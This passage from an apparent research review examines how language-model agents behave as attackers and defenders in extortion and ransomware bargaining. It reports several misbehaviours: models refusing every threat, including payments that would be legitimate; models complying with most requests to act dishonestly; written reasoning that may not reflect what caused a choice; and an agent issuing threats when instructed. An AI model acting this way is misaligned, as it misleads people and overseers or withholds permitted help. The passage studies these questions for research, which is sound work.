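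Safety training could have a larger effect by making an agent refuse to take part. In the surrogate-goal study, Oesterheld and colleagues had to tell some models when to give in, because those models otherwise tended to refuse every threat. A defender's agent that never pays would work like the commitment to refuse discussed earlier, with the same weaknesses. It would also be useless to a hospital that wanted to pay for a decryption key.

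A refusal by the attacker's agent gives victims only limited protection, because the attacker can try another model or write the demand themselves. Instructions can also override a model's honesty. Affonso cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which language models complied with 79% to 98% of requests to act dishonestly, while people complied with 42%.

Affonso also cites work by Cheung and colleagues suggesting that training on human feedback strengthens a model's preference for harm by inaction over harm by action, to well above the human level. An attacker's agent with that preference might refuse only part of its task, leaving files locked when a victim won't pay but declining to publish stolen data. If so, its threats to publish would be less credible than a person's. This is a guess, and none of these experiments measures how often current models would refuse to demand a ransom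 or to pay one.

### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Researchers can read what a language model writes before it acts, which they can't do with a human negotiator. In Chupilkin's games, the models' reasoning changed with the rules. When the game had a known end, the models reasoned backwards from the last period in about 27% of entries, compared with 1% in the basic version. This suggests that they recognised the structure of the game and weren't attacking at random.

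Chupilkin warns, though, that such a log is generated text and doesn't directly show what caused the choice. Shi and colleagues give the same warning about the private plans in their study. A model could learn game-theoretic reasoning from textbooks and recite it while some other feature of the prompt determined its action. A good test would be to change the payoffs and see whether the choices change. Chupilkin's results can't settle this because his two-agent versions all had the same payoffs and differed only in whether the agents knew the length of the game and whether they could send messages.

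Suppose that a defender obtained the private log of an attacker's agent and found a plan to delete the data after payment. Judging by the evidence from broken announcements, the plan would predict the agent's action better than its public promise does, but it would give no information about what the attacker will do.

### Bargaining under threat

Most of these experiments concern trades or dilemmas in which neither side can demand money by threatening to harm the other. Searches of the literature found no test in which two language models bargain over an extortion payment. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) say they know of no earlier study devoted to coercion between AI agents.

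Their own study mostly concerns agents that need another agent's approval. Threats had a smaller and less consistent effect on approval than persuasion or deception, and the reviewing agent never gave an explicit threat as its reason for approving. In a part of the study closer to extortion, two agents negotiated a meeting time on behalf of different people, and the researchers told one of them to use threats to get the slot it wanted. Threats brought that agent some gains, but talks that ended without a deal largely cancelled them out. Selten's kidnapper and Ryan and colleagues' ransomware gang face the same trade-off. However, the agents were negotiating over a meeting time rather than a ransom, and the threatening agent was following an instruction rather than deciding for itself whether threats were worthwhile.

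The theory's best-supported assumption is that agents respond to incentives in roughly the predicted direction, especially when the rules are short and the payoffs explicit. The assumption that each agent has a fixed limit on what it will accept fails for weaker models, which sometimes accept deals that hurt their owners. It is also doubtful that strategies stay the same across models, or that behavior depends only on the stakes and the information, not on the wording.

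No one has tested whether a language model can tell a credible threat from an empty one, although most of the disagreement about extortion depends on the answer. The three-move game would make a simple test. An experimenter could keep the attacker's demand and wording the same, and change only whether the attacker has a buyer for the data and whether it would lose future ransoms by cheating. A defender's agent that fits the theory should pay only when both the threat and the promise are credible. If it paid just as often in every version, it would be responding to the wording of the threat, and attackers with no buyer and no commitment device could make money from it.
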